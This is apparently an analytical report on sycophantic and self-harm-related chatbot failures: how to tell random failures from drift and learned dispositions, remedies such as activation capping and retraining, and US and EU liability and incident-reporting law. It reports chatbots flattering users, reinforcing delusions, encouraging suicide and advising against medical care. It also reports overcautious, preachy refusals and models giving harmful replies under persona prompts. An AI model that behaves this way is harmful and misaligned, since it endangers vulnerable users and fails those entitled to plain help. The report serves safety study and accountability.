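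OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in simulated high-risk conversations. Changes to policies and training raised that rate within single conversations. The tests across multiple conversations used GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
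| Several conversations | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI published no baseline rates, so these gains are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% safe replies, which would leave most replies unsafe. It could also mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters of the failures. A rate that grows by half can't have started above two-thirds, so at least a third of the replies in the long self-harm tests must have fallen short before the update. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, at least half fell short.

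These were deliberately difficult cases, so the rates don't apply to ordinary users. OpenAI described its offline tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.1, as close to a "worst case", typically using very long conversations seeded with bad replies from older models.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about suicidal intent could carry over into a user's later chats. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries.

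Summaries give a chatbot information it would otherwise lack or overlook. They are less likely to help when the chatbot has the information and goes along with the user anyway. In those cases, a company would need to monitor the conversation as it develops and step in. A single early correction may not help much. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in their simulated conversations, later replies improved by only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

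Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that filters that judge each reply alone largely miss harm that builds up over a conversation. They suggest that products could classify the risk at every turn and edit a reply before displaying it. This would also keep the user from seeing the original bad reply.

It is hard to judge when to step in. When 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges for concern, two clinicians' scores for the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, and a clinician's score correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49. A monitor built on such judgements would sometimes act too early or too late. The company would also have to analyse intimate conversations in full, including the great majority that carry no risk.

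Developers can also intervene in the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues set a floor on a model's position along the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a reply is to the model's usual assistant character. They call this activation capping. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the floor, the method replaces h with:

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

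Here h·v is the current position on the axis. If it is at or above the floor, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the floor is 10 and the position is 4, the minimum is −6, so the method adds 6v, which raises the position to 10. The parts of h unrelated to the axis stay the same.

The researchers tested several floors and chose the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 sampled replies, which was close to the ordinary assistant's average. They applied it to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that told the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Without the floor, such prompts had drawn harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so at least a quarter of the replies would still be harmful with it. The models did no worse overall on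 tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That experiment doesn't measure drift, because each prompt imposed the character in a single step. The evidence for long conversations is a few case studies. In one, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the floor in place, Qwen gave more measured answers and didn't reinforce the belief. Lu and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial models, and they describe using the method in a working product as an open challenge.

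### Disposition

Removing a learned tendency usually means changing the training or returning to a version that never had it. Rollback is fast, as the GPT-4o case showed, but it works only if such a version exists. Retiring a model takes its faults out of use, but its successor may acquire the same ones if it is trained with the same reward or on the old model's replies.

Instructions are easier to change than training, but they have less effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that system prompts affect replies less than changes to training do. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), telling models that a question might contain false information improved their accuracy by 1.6% to 3.6%, while the best training method improved it by 31.9% to 46.4%.

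More training with the same reward can make a learned disposition worse. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are sycophantic, but half of its top-scoring replies are. Training the model to favour top-scoring replies would push its sycophancy rate towards 50%. Developers therefore have to change the reward or the data it is learned from.

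For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, because a single score can't distinguish a model that gives in to the user from one that ignores the evidence it was given. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a form of pressure that the training hadn't included. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest other interventions, such as auditing and reweighting the preference data or checking the instructions given to automated judges.

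Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking personal guidance. Anthropic focused on relationships. Its researchers studied how users pushed back in those conversations and wrote artificial scenarios based on the patterns. During training, Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's published principles.

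The table shows the reductions that companies have reported since 2025.

| Comparison | What the company measured | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5's main model | Sycophantic replies in early tests on live traffic | 69% for free users, 75% for paying users |
| GPT-5 in August 2025 to October 2025 | Replies to users in distress that fell short of OpenAI's standard | 65–80% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to the Claude 4.5 models | Sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in simulated conversations | 70–85% |
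| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Sycophancy in relationship conversations that had already gone wrong | About half |

The companies ran all these tests themselves. The second row, which comes from OpenAI's account of an update it developed with more than 170 mental-health experts, has some outside support. Kirgis and colleagues found much better behaviour in OpenAI's chat model in October 2025 than another project had found in August. Every row compares whole model versions, which differ in many ways, so Anthropic says it can't make a causal claim about how much its new training data contributed.

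Training against sycophancy can also go too far. In one test, Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users and reduced the tendency in Opus. The company sees this as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. The low scores also mean that a model with little sycophancy in new conversations can still continue a bad pattern already in its context.

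OpenAI has also had complaints about tone, and acknowledges in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the previous version could be preachy, refuse questions it could have answered safely, and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It doesn't attribute these problems to training against sycophancy, so the connection is only a possibility.

The best-measured side effect of training a chatbot to resist pressure is that it also resists valid evidence. A chatbot that names the wrong composer should change its answer when the user supplies a reference note with the right one, but not when the user merely asks "are you sure?" Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both behaviours in four small open models, using four sets of questions. On a set of fact-checking questions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure.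 The rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it accepted valid evidence fell by 53.7 points. When the user presented the evidence as their own opinion, the acceptance rate fell by 48.9 points.

This training reduced unjustified changes of answer in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 the model also became less likely to accept valid corrections. Training for both goals together still failed to improve both in seven of the 16. Rejecting valid corrections could be dangerous in a chatbot that gives health advice, because it might stand by a wrong dose even when the user quotes the correct one from a leaflet.

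The trade-off may be avoidable. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when replies are too short for a model to finish its reasoning. With longer replies, they no longer did, and self-correction became the larger effect. Developers who test only short answers could therefore reject a training method that would work well in ordinary conversation.

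### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose a company mistakes a learned disposition for random error and adds a filter. The chatbot still produces harmful replies to 5% of messages that contain the trigger. If the filter misses a tenth of those replies, 0.5% of such messages get a harmful reply, five times the unfiltered rate of 0.1% for other messages. The filter may also miss kinds of harm that its developers didn't anticipate, such as warm agreement with a plan to stop taking medication.

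The filter does not protect people who reach the model by another route. In tests by Cantor and colleagues, Claude directly answered one very-high-risk question all 100 times through the programming interface, but never in its consumer app. Whatever controls prevented a direct answer in the app did not remove the model's underlying tendency to give one.

The opposite mistake is to retrain a model because of one rare random error. If a message gets a harmful reply one time in a million, the company would need about three million consecutive harmless replies to show that retraining had brought the rate below that level. It would be unlikely to know whether the retraining had worked, and the retraining could introduce new faults.

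Of the models Ma and colleagues tested, Qwen3 8B was the most resistant to pressure before any extra training. It abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers on average, compared with 50% to 74% for the others. Training it to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four sets of questions, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Although a 17.1% rate isn't a random failure as defined here, the result shows that retraining can backfire when a model has relatively little to correct.

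### What organisations do after incidents

Few public records show whether organisations match the remedy to the cause. The largest study of their responses, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), covers 9,705 entries from three databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies. The entries involve all kinds of AI, and the study uses a single news article for each. A language model extracted the reported responses and sorted them into 32 types.

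The model found no reported response in 2,803 entries, some of which may not describe real AI incidents. The researchers classified 6,893 of the rest, many of which had several responses. The table shows the range across the three databases.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or enforcement action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
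| Restriction of a system, feature or use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Investigation was the most common single type, since the legal category combines two. When the class of failure is unknown, an investigation is the right first step, but the label doesn't show whether anyone replayed a conversation or compared model versions. Most of the study's chatbot examples are also changes around the model. When a family sued Character.AI after a teenager's suicide, the company announced that it had hired new managers for safety and content policy and more safety engineers. After criticism of how ChatGPT handled distress, OpenAI changed how it answers personal questions and added break reminders.

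News coverage distorts the picture of these responses. Lawsuits and fines are public, but companies usually don't disclose retraining, red-teaming or changes to monitoring. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that denial is probably also undercounted, because journalists rarely write about an organisation's silence. They recorded what organisations reportedly did without checking whether it happened or reduced harm, so the study can't show which remedies work.

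### Several remedies at once

A company often has to act before it knows what kind of failure occurred. Replaying a conversation under several conditions takes time, and other users may be getting similar replies in the meantime. It makes sense to start with quick, reversible measures, such as a stricter filter, a shorter context or a rollback. The company should keep the original model version and the full log, because it will need both to find the cause. Retraining can wait until the replays point to a learned disposition.

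Keeping several remedies in place afterwards can also help. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful replies and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same replies, the second adds nothing. A checker built from the same model as the chatbot may well make the same mistakes, so a company gains more from safeguards that work in different ways.

Correcting one disposition may leave others untouched. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), researchers trained a model to be more or less sycophantic, then gave it 296 clearly harmful requests. Its willingness to refuse them didn't consistently rise or fall with its sycophancy. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering would still need separate protection against requests for dangerous information.

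*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues for changing both how chatbots are trained and how they respond during a conversation. Developers would reward justified disagreement in training, and the chatbot would prompt users to reconsider when they repeatedly sought approval for a weak idea. The paper does not test these measures, but they would complement each other because training could lower the overall rate of sycophantic agreement, while the prompts could respond to a pattern that only becomes visible over several turns.

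Adding several safeguards at once makes it hard to tell which ones work. A company might keep one that only annoys users, or remove the one that prevents most of the harm. To find out, it could replay the logged conversation a few hundred times with all the safeguards on, then repeat this with each one switched off in turn.

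## What do the law and fair disclosure require for each kind of failure?

A company that traces a harmful reply to chance, drift or a disposition knows what to repair, but it may also owe compensation to the user, a report to a regulator or a warning to other users. In the United States, compensation claims against chatbot companies rely heavily on product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. This law recognises three kinds of defect, but they don't correspond exactly to the three kinds of chatbot failure.

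### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined the three in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many US courts follow:

- **Manufacturing defect.** The product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. One bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack.
- **Design defect.** The product carries a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, and leaving out that alternative makes it not reasonably safe.
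- **Failure to warn.** Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists all three as possible claims if courts treat a chatbot as a product.

Random failures look most like manufacturing defects, because both are rare and nobody can predict which customer they will affect. But a manufacturing defect makes one unit different from the rest, as a crack does to a bottle. Everyone using the same version of a chatbot gets the same trained model, so when the software samples a one-in-a-million harmful reply, that user's copy is not defective. A server that loaded a corrupted copy of the model would be closer to the cracked bottle.

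A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot's intended design is the behaviour the company says it wants. OpenAI publishes "Model Specifications", which, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), set the policies for its products. A reply that encourages suicide departs from those guidelines, however rare it is. If a court accepted that such a departure is a manufacturing defect, calling the failure random would hurt the company, because the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness or a safer alternative. The argument is ingenious but probably too broad, because it would make almost any bad reply a manufacturing defect. Training makes some replies unlikely without ruling them out, so the guidelines describe a goal.

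A random failure fits design defect better, since the company chose the temperature and the filters. Courts generally weigh the risk of the existing design against the cost of a safer one. Suppose a chatbot receives 20 million health messages a day and gives a harmful reply to one in a million, or 7,300 a year. If one in 1,000 of those replies leads to a serious injury, and each injury costs $10 million, the expected harm is $73 million a year. A checker that blocks 90% of harmful replies would prevent about $66 million of that harm. At half a cent per message, it would cost $36.5 million a year. On these invented figures, leaving the checker out would be hard to defend, although a court would also have to consider false alarms.

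California, where many of the private suits are, has its own rules. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), plaintiffs there can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that its design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A learned disposition is the most natural design defect, and an earlier version of the model may supply the safer alternative. The plaintiff still has to connect the design to the particular reply. If p₁ is the failure rate of the version the user had and p₀ is the rate of the alternative, the share of harmful replies that the alternative would have prevented is:

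(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

In the invented medication case, replaying the full history produced 40 harmful replies out of 200 in the disposition example, compared with 3 out of 200 on the earlier version. The extra 37 replies are 92.5% of the 40, well above the "more likely than not" standard of civil cases. In the mixed example the counts were 44 and 20, which gives 55%, but the 95% interval is roughly 26% to 72%, so two experts could honestly disagree about whether that plaintiff had met the standard. Some US courts have reasoned similarly about drugs and chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. The chatbot calculation concerns only the reply, so the plaintiff would also need evidence that the reply led to the injury.

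Drift can be a design defect too, if a shorter context or a safety summary would have prevented the harm. Of the three kinds of failure, drift also best fits a failure-to-warn claim, because a user who knows that long conversations are riskier can start a new one. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, so it could hardly claim ignorance of the risk after that. For earlier incidents, a plaintiff in California would have to show that the risk was known or that the best available science could have revealed it.

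A warning doesn't necessarily excuse the design. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats warnings as no substitute for a reasonably safe product. This is sensible for chatbots, because a person who believes a chatbot has a soul may not take much notice of small print about long conversations.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

These theories apply only if the chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

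The best-known ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to characters on Character.AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that software isn't a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 the court rejected that argument and let the design-defect claim proceed.

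Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) reads the ruling as finding that the app is a product if the alleged defect comes from its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the same limit and contrasts design with "ideas or expression". But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. They differ partly because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The parties settled before anyone had to prove that Character.AI was defective.

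The classification matters more legally because of the distinction between design and expression. Objecting to a single sentence comes close to objecting to expression, so a plaintiff has a much stronger claim about design after showing that the app gives many users the same kind of reply whenever a trigger is present. Lawyers for an injured user therefore have a reason to call the failure a disposition before anyone has replayed the conversation.

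Another procedural ruling came in a federal suit over a murder-suicide, in which the family alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users. OpenAI failed to get the case dismissed or paused while a related one continued in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling is not evidence of how ChatGPT was designed.

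### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight complaints are therefore closer to one investigation than to eight independent ones, although the courts could reach different conclusions.

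The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states present its sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also allege the harms were foreseeable.

The main charge, however, is deception. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety and, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), of failing to disclose known risks adequately. A deception claim doesn't depend on whether chance, drift or disposition caused the harmful responses. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers while knowing that it often gives teenagers dangerous advice, the statement is misleading whatever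 the cause. The cause matters more for the court orders the states want, because an order to change how ChatGPT works has to specify what to change.

In a reply quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, OpenAI describes its age-specific protections as industry-leading, concedes that "no system can be perfect", and lists its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. OpenAI was speaking to the press, not making a legal defence, and didn't claim that the failures were random. Product-liability law doesn't require perfection. But "no system can be perfect" is as true of a chatbot that fails once in twenty replies as of one that fails once in ten million, so without a failure rate it can't rebut the allegation.

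Changes to ChatGPT could also complicate the cases. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and the campaign group Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended. Evidence about an old version can support penalties for past conduct, but a state would need to show that the current product still has the fault to justify changing it.

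Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Quartz (2026) lists four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

The Florida Attorney General's complaint describes both variable and consistent failures. As evidence of unreliability, it cites a study in which two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Elsewhere, the complaint calls sycophancy "a design feature". Both allegations could be true, since a chatbot that responds inconsistently to symptoms can still reliably flatter users' beliefs, but they would need different evidence and remedies.

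The haemorrhage example doesn't show that the failure was random. The messages differed slightly and each user got only one reply, so either sampling or wording could explain the result. Sending each message 200 times would help to show which it was. If each message produced bad advice half the time, the difference between the users would have been luck, but a chatbot that failed that often would still be dangerous.

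According to ArcaMax, Florida also alleges that OpenAI engineered the chatbot to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and more paid subscriptions. Proof of that motive would matter a great deal for blame and possibly for damages, but it would not change how the failure is classified.

### The private suits

Private plaintiffs have described the failures in similar terms. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, represents both Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, and Allan Brooks, whose conversation about mathematics ran to a million words. Its *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) and *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) use the same sentence to deny that the harm was "a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" and attribute it to deliberate design. The fifty or more reassurances in Brooks's transcript give some independent reason to doubt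 that his case was chance. The repeated sentence adds nothing to that evidence, because it is a standard legal claim rather than the result of testing each conversation.

The claims vary more than that sentence suggests:

- Alice Carrier died by suicide after discussing it with GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed the model for sycophantic conversations to keep users engaged. This is a claim about a disposition.
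- Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns a man whom GPT-4o allegedly persuaded that he didn't need medical care. It alleges that the safeguards OpenAI had advertised failed him and that the warnings were inadequate. Such a claim could succeed without proof of why the safeguards failed.
- In Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff claims both design defect and failure to warn, along with negligence.
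- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence. On that theory, it matters what the chatbot did, not how often it would do it again.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge can deal with their common questions. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. One of the three concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

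Coordinating lawsuits makes sense when they allege a learned disposition. If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be sycophantic, their cases share a central question and much of the evidence, such as internal tests and comparisons between versions. Twelve cases of random failure would have little in common apart from the company's general precautions.

### What companies have to report

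Lawsuits address harm after it occurs, often years later. Incident-reporting laws are meant to give authorities information sooner, but most either don't cover harm to a single user or don't require reports to state the cause.

| Law | Start date | Covers harm to one user of a chatbot? | Requires a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Almost never | No |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026, with annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Only indirectly, through counts of crisis referrals | No |
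| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Almost never | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the chatbot is classed as high-risk | The company has to investigate |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, if the harm is serious | Yes, for companies that follow the code of practice |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Yes, through a claim for compensation | No report, but courts can order disclosure |

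SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law limits the term to events such as a model theft or loss of control that causes injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

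Even a disposition that harmed 60 people in separate conversations would probably fall outside this definition, because the law limits catastrophic risk to certain kinds of conduct and encouraging suicide isn't one of them. The listed kinds include help with weapons of mass destruction and unsupervised acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them. A required report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to include the cause.

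New York's RAISE Act covers the same kind of catastrophe. It gives companies 72 hours to report, which makes a reliable account of the cause even less likely.

SB 243 is much more relevant because it covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. ChatGPT arguably fits that definition, although a company could dispute it. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts.

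A count of referrals doesn't show how often the chatbot failed to refer someone it should have. The count could rise because more users were in distress, because the company got better at detecting distress, or because it started showing referrals to people who didn't need them. It would be more informative to report how many conversations called for a referral and how many of those lacked one.

SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a rule about drift. If safeguards weaken within the first few replies, as they did in Salmani and Lewis's tests, a reminder after three hours comes far too late.

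The EU AI Act defines harm more broadly. Its "serious incidents" include a death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, so a single suicide could qualify. Once the provider of a high-risk system has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 if someone died. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That would help preserve the model version needed for replay. But an ordinary general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, and the EU has moved to delay most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

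A separate rule applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful ones. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

The code requires the company to write a root-cause analysis. It must describe the outputs that led to the harm, the factors that contributed to them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as near misses. An investigator could report a random failure, drift or a disposition under those headings. But the code doesn't require a replay, so a company might describe a plausible cause without measuring how often the reply recurs. The analysis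 also goes to the regulator rather than the public.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Under its single definition, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A plaintiff therefore doesn't have to fit a harmful reply into one of the three US categories of defect. Compensation can cover medically recognised damage to psychological health. The directive doesn't create a duty to report incidents.

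Lawsuits under the directive may still reveal what caused a failure. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that deleted its logs or retired the only copy of a model could be in a difficult position, although the directive limits disclosure to evidence the company has. As in the United States, whether product liability covers a chatbot's expression is open to argument, because the directive's introductory text excludes pure information from the definition of a product.

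The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can also demand internal records. In September 2025, it opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including records of safety incidents and safeguards. The subpoenas are part of an investigation and don't establish that either company broke the law. The records could show how the companies classify failures, if they do.

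### What it would be fair to disclose

None of these laws requires a company to tell its users whether a failure was random, caused by drift, or dispositional. The argument for telling them is one of fairness. People who bear a risk should get the information that would help them deal with it, and which information helps depends on the kind of failure.

**Random failure.** Users can do little to avoid a rare harmful reply, but they can benefit from knowing how rare it is. A company should publish the measured failure rate for each serious kind of harm, with the number of prompts, the number of repeats, and the model version. It should also say whether it tested the app or the programming interface.

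Suppose a company sends its chatbot 200 messages about suicide, 500 times each, and finds eight harmful replies in 100,000. The overall rate is 0.008%, with a 95% interval of about 0.003% to 0.016% if the failures are independent. But if all eight replies came from one message, the rate for that message is 1.6%, and the failure no longer looks random. Publishing the highest rate for any single message alongside the average would show whether failures are concentrated in this way. The company should retest that message with new samples, because the highest of 200 measured rates usually overstates the true rate for its message.

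Georgetown Law's list of questions for AI companies includes which metrics and benchmarks they use to test for sycophancy before release, and whether they will publish them. Companies would also need to disclose the number of replies tested, because finding no sycophancy in 20 replies rules out far less than finding none in 30,000.

**Drift.** Users can respond to drift by ending the conversation or checking the chatbot's advice elsewhere, so they need a warning before the risk has risen much. The warning should appear in the chat, because someone who has been talking to a chatbot for hours is unlikely to see a notice on a company blog.

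Companies should also publish failure rates by conversation length, measured by sending the same final messages after short, medium and long histories. Georgetown Law asks whether companies have run controlled experiments comparing short sessions with longer ones that use memory, and what they found. The comparison should include neutral histories as well as emotional ones. If only the emotional histories raised the failure rate, a warning about length would be misleading, and someone could be harmed in a short conversation they thought was safe.

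OpenAI gave a warning of this kind in August 2025, but didn't specify what length of conversation was too long. If it published the rates behind the improvements it announced in May 2026, users could judge how much risk remained.

**Disposition.** People may still be acting on a faulty version's advice after the company has replaced it. Someone who stopped taking a medicine in April on the chatbot's advice needs to hear about the fault even if the company fixed it in May. The company should therefore notify people who used the affected version, tell them the dates and the kind of reply involved, and explain what it has changed.

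US law already requires carmakers to notify owners of a safety defect and explain the risk and the remedy, even if their own car has not failed. Georgetown Law asks how AI companies have informed individual users who received dangerous sycophantic replies and, if they haven't, why not. It also asks for concrete changes to training data, fine-tuning or evaluation rather than general promises.

OpenAI's two posts about the GPT-4o update partly met the standard of fair disclosure. They identified the version, the dates and the rollback, and the longer one explained how the training had gone wrong. But a public post mainly reaches people who follow news about the company. OpenAI could have sent a short message in ChatGPT to everyone who used it during those days, telling them that it had been unusually likely to agree with them and suggesting that they reconsider any important decision they had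 made with its help.

The company could send the notice to everyone who used the version. Searching for the people most at risk would be more precise, but it would require scanning intimate conversations and would miss anyone whose distress the classifier didn't detect. A general notice would worry some people unnecessarily, but that seems a lesser harm when the fault is serious and the message is brief.

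| Kind of failure | Who most needs to know | What to disclose | What the listed laws require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | Anyone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot | Failure rates, test sizes and the worst result for a single message | No public failure rate |
| Drift | People in long conversations | A warning in the chat and failure rates by length | Break reminders for known minors under SB 243 |
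| Disposition | People who used the affected version | Direct notice, dates, trigger and fix | A confidential root-cause analysis under the EU code |

### Objections to disclosure

Published failure rates can mislead, because a company that tests difficult conversations will report a higher rate than one that tests easy ones, even if its chatbot is safer. If regulators or customers reward the lowest rate, companies will have a reason to choose easy tests. An independent body could reduce the problem by running the same tests on every chatbot and keeping some of the test messages secret, so that developers can't train on them. Companies would still need to publish results for their own products' typical conversations, because no common test can represent them all.

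The cause of an incident will often be unknown when a report is due. In the invented medication case, investigators could generate all 1,200 replies in a few hours, but finding suitable histories from other users and checking the grades could take weeks. Requiring companies to name a cause within 72 hours would encourage them to guess. The EU code handles this better by having the company update its initial report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. In the initial report, the company could give the model version, confirm that it has saved the log, and say that the cause is unknown.

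Disclosing some details could help people misuse a chatbot. If a company published the wording of a request that gets past its safeguards 19% of the time, others could use it. The company can usually withhold the wording and still disclose the topic, the rate and the chatbot's version. It could share the exact messages in confidence with a regulator or an outside tester. Misuse is less of a concern when disclosing sycophancy, because people don't need special wording to make a chatbot agree with them.

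Privacy is harder to protect, because even an anonymous description may identify someone whose death was in the news. Companies shouldn't publish transcripts without consent from the user or their family. Replay counts reveal much less, and they are what outsiders most need to classify an incident.

A more awkward objection is that each side benefits from a particular label, since a failure sounds unavoidable if the company calls it random and deliberate if the plaintiff calls it designed. What a company discloses can also be used in court, so it may prefer not to run a test that could produce damaging evidence. Federal courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to use a later repair as proof that the original design was defective. California's Supreme Court declined to apply the state's equivalent rule to strict product liability in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), so plaintiffs in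 the coordinated cases might be able to use a rollback against OpenAI.

Legislators could protect timely reports and repairs from being used in this way, while keeping the underlying facts available to both sides. They could also require replay after a death or serious injury, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding the test. These rules would have to apply to every company, because otherwise careful companies would create more evidence against themselves than careless ones.

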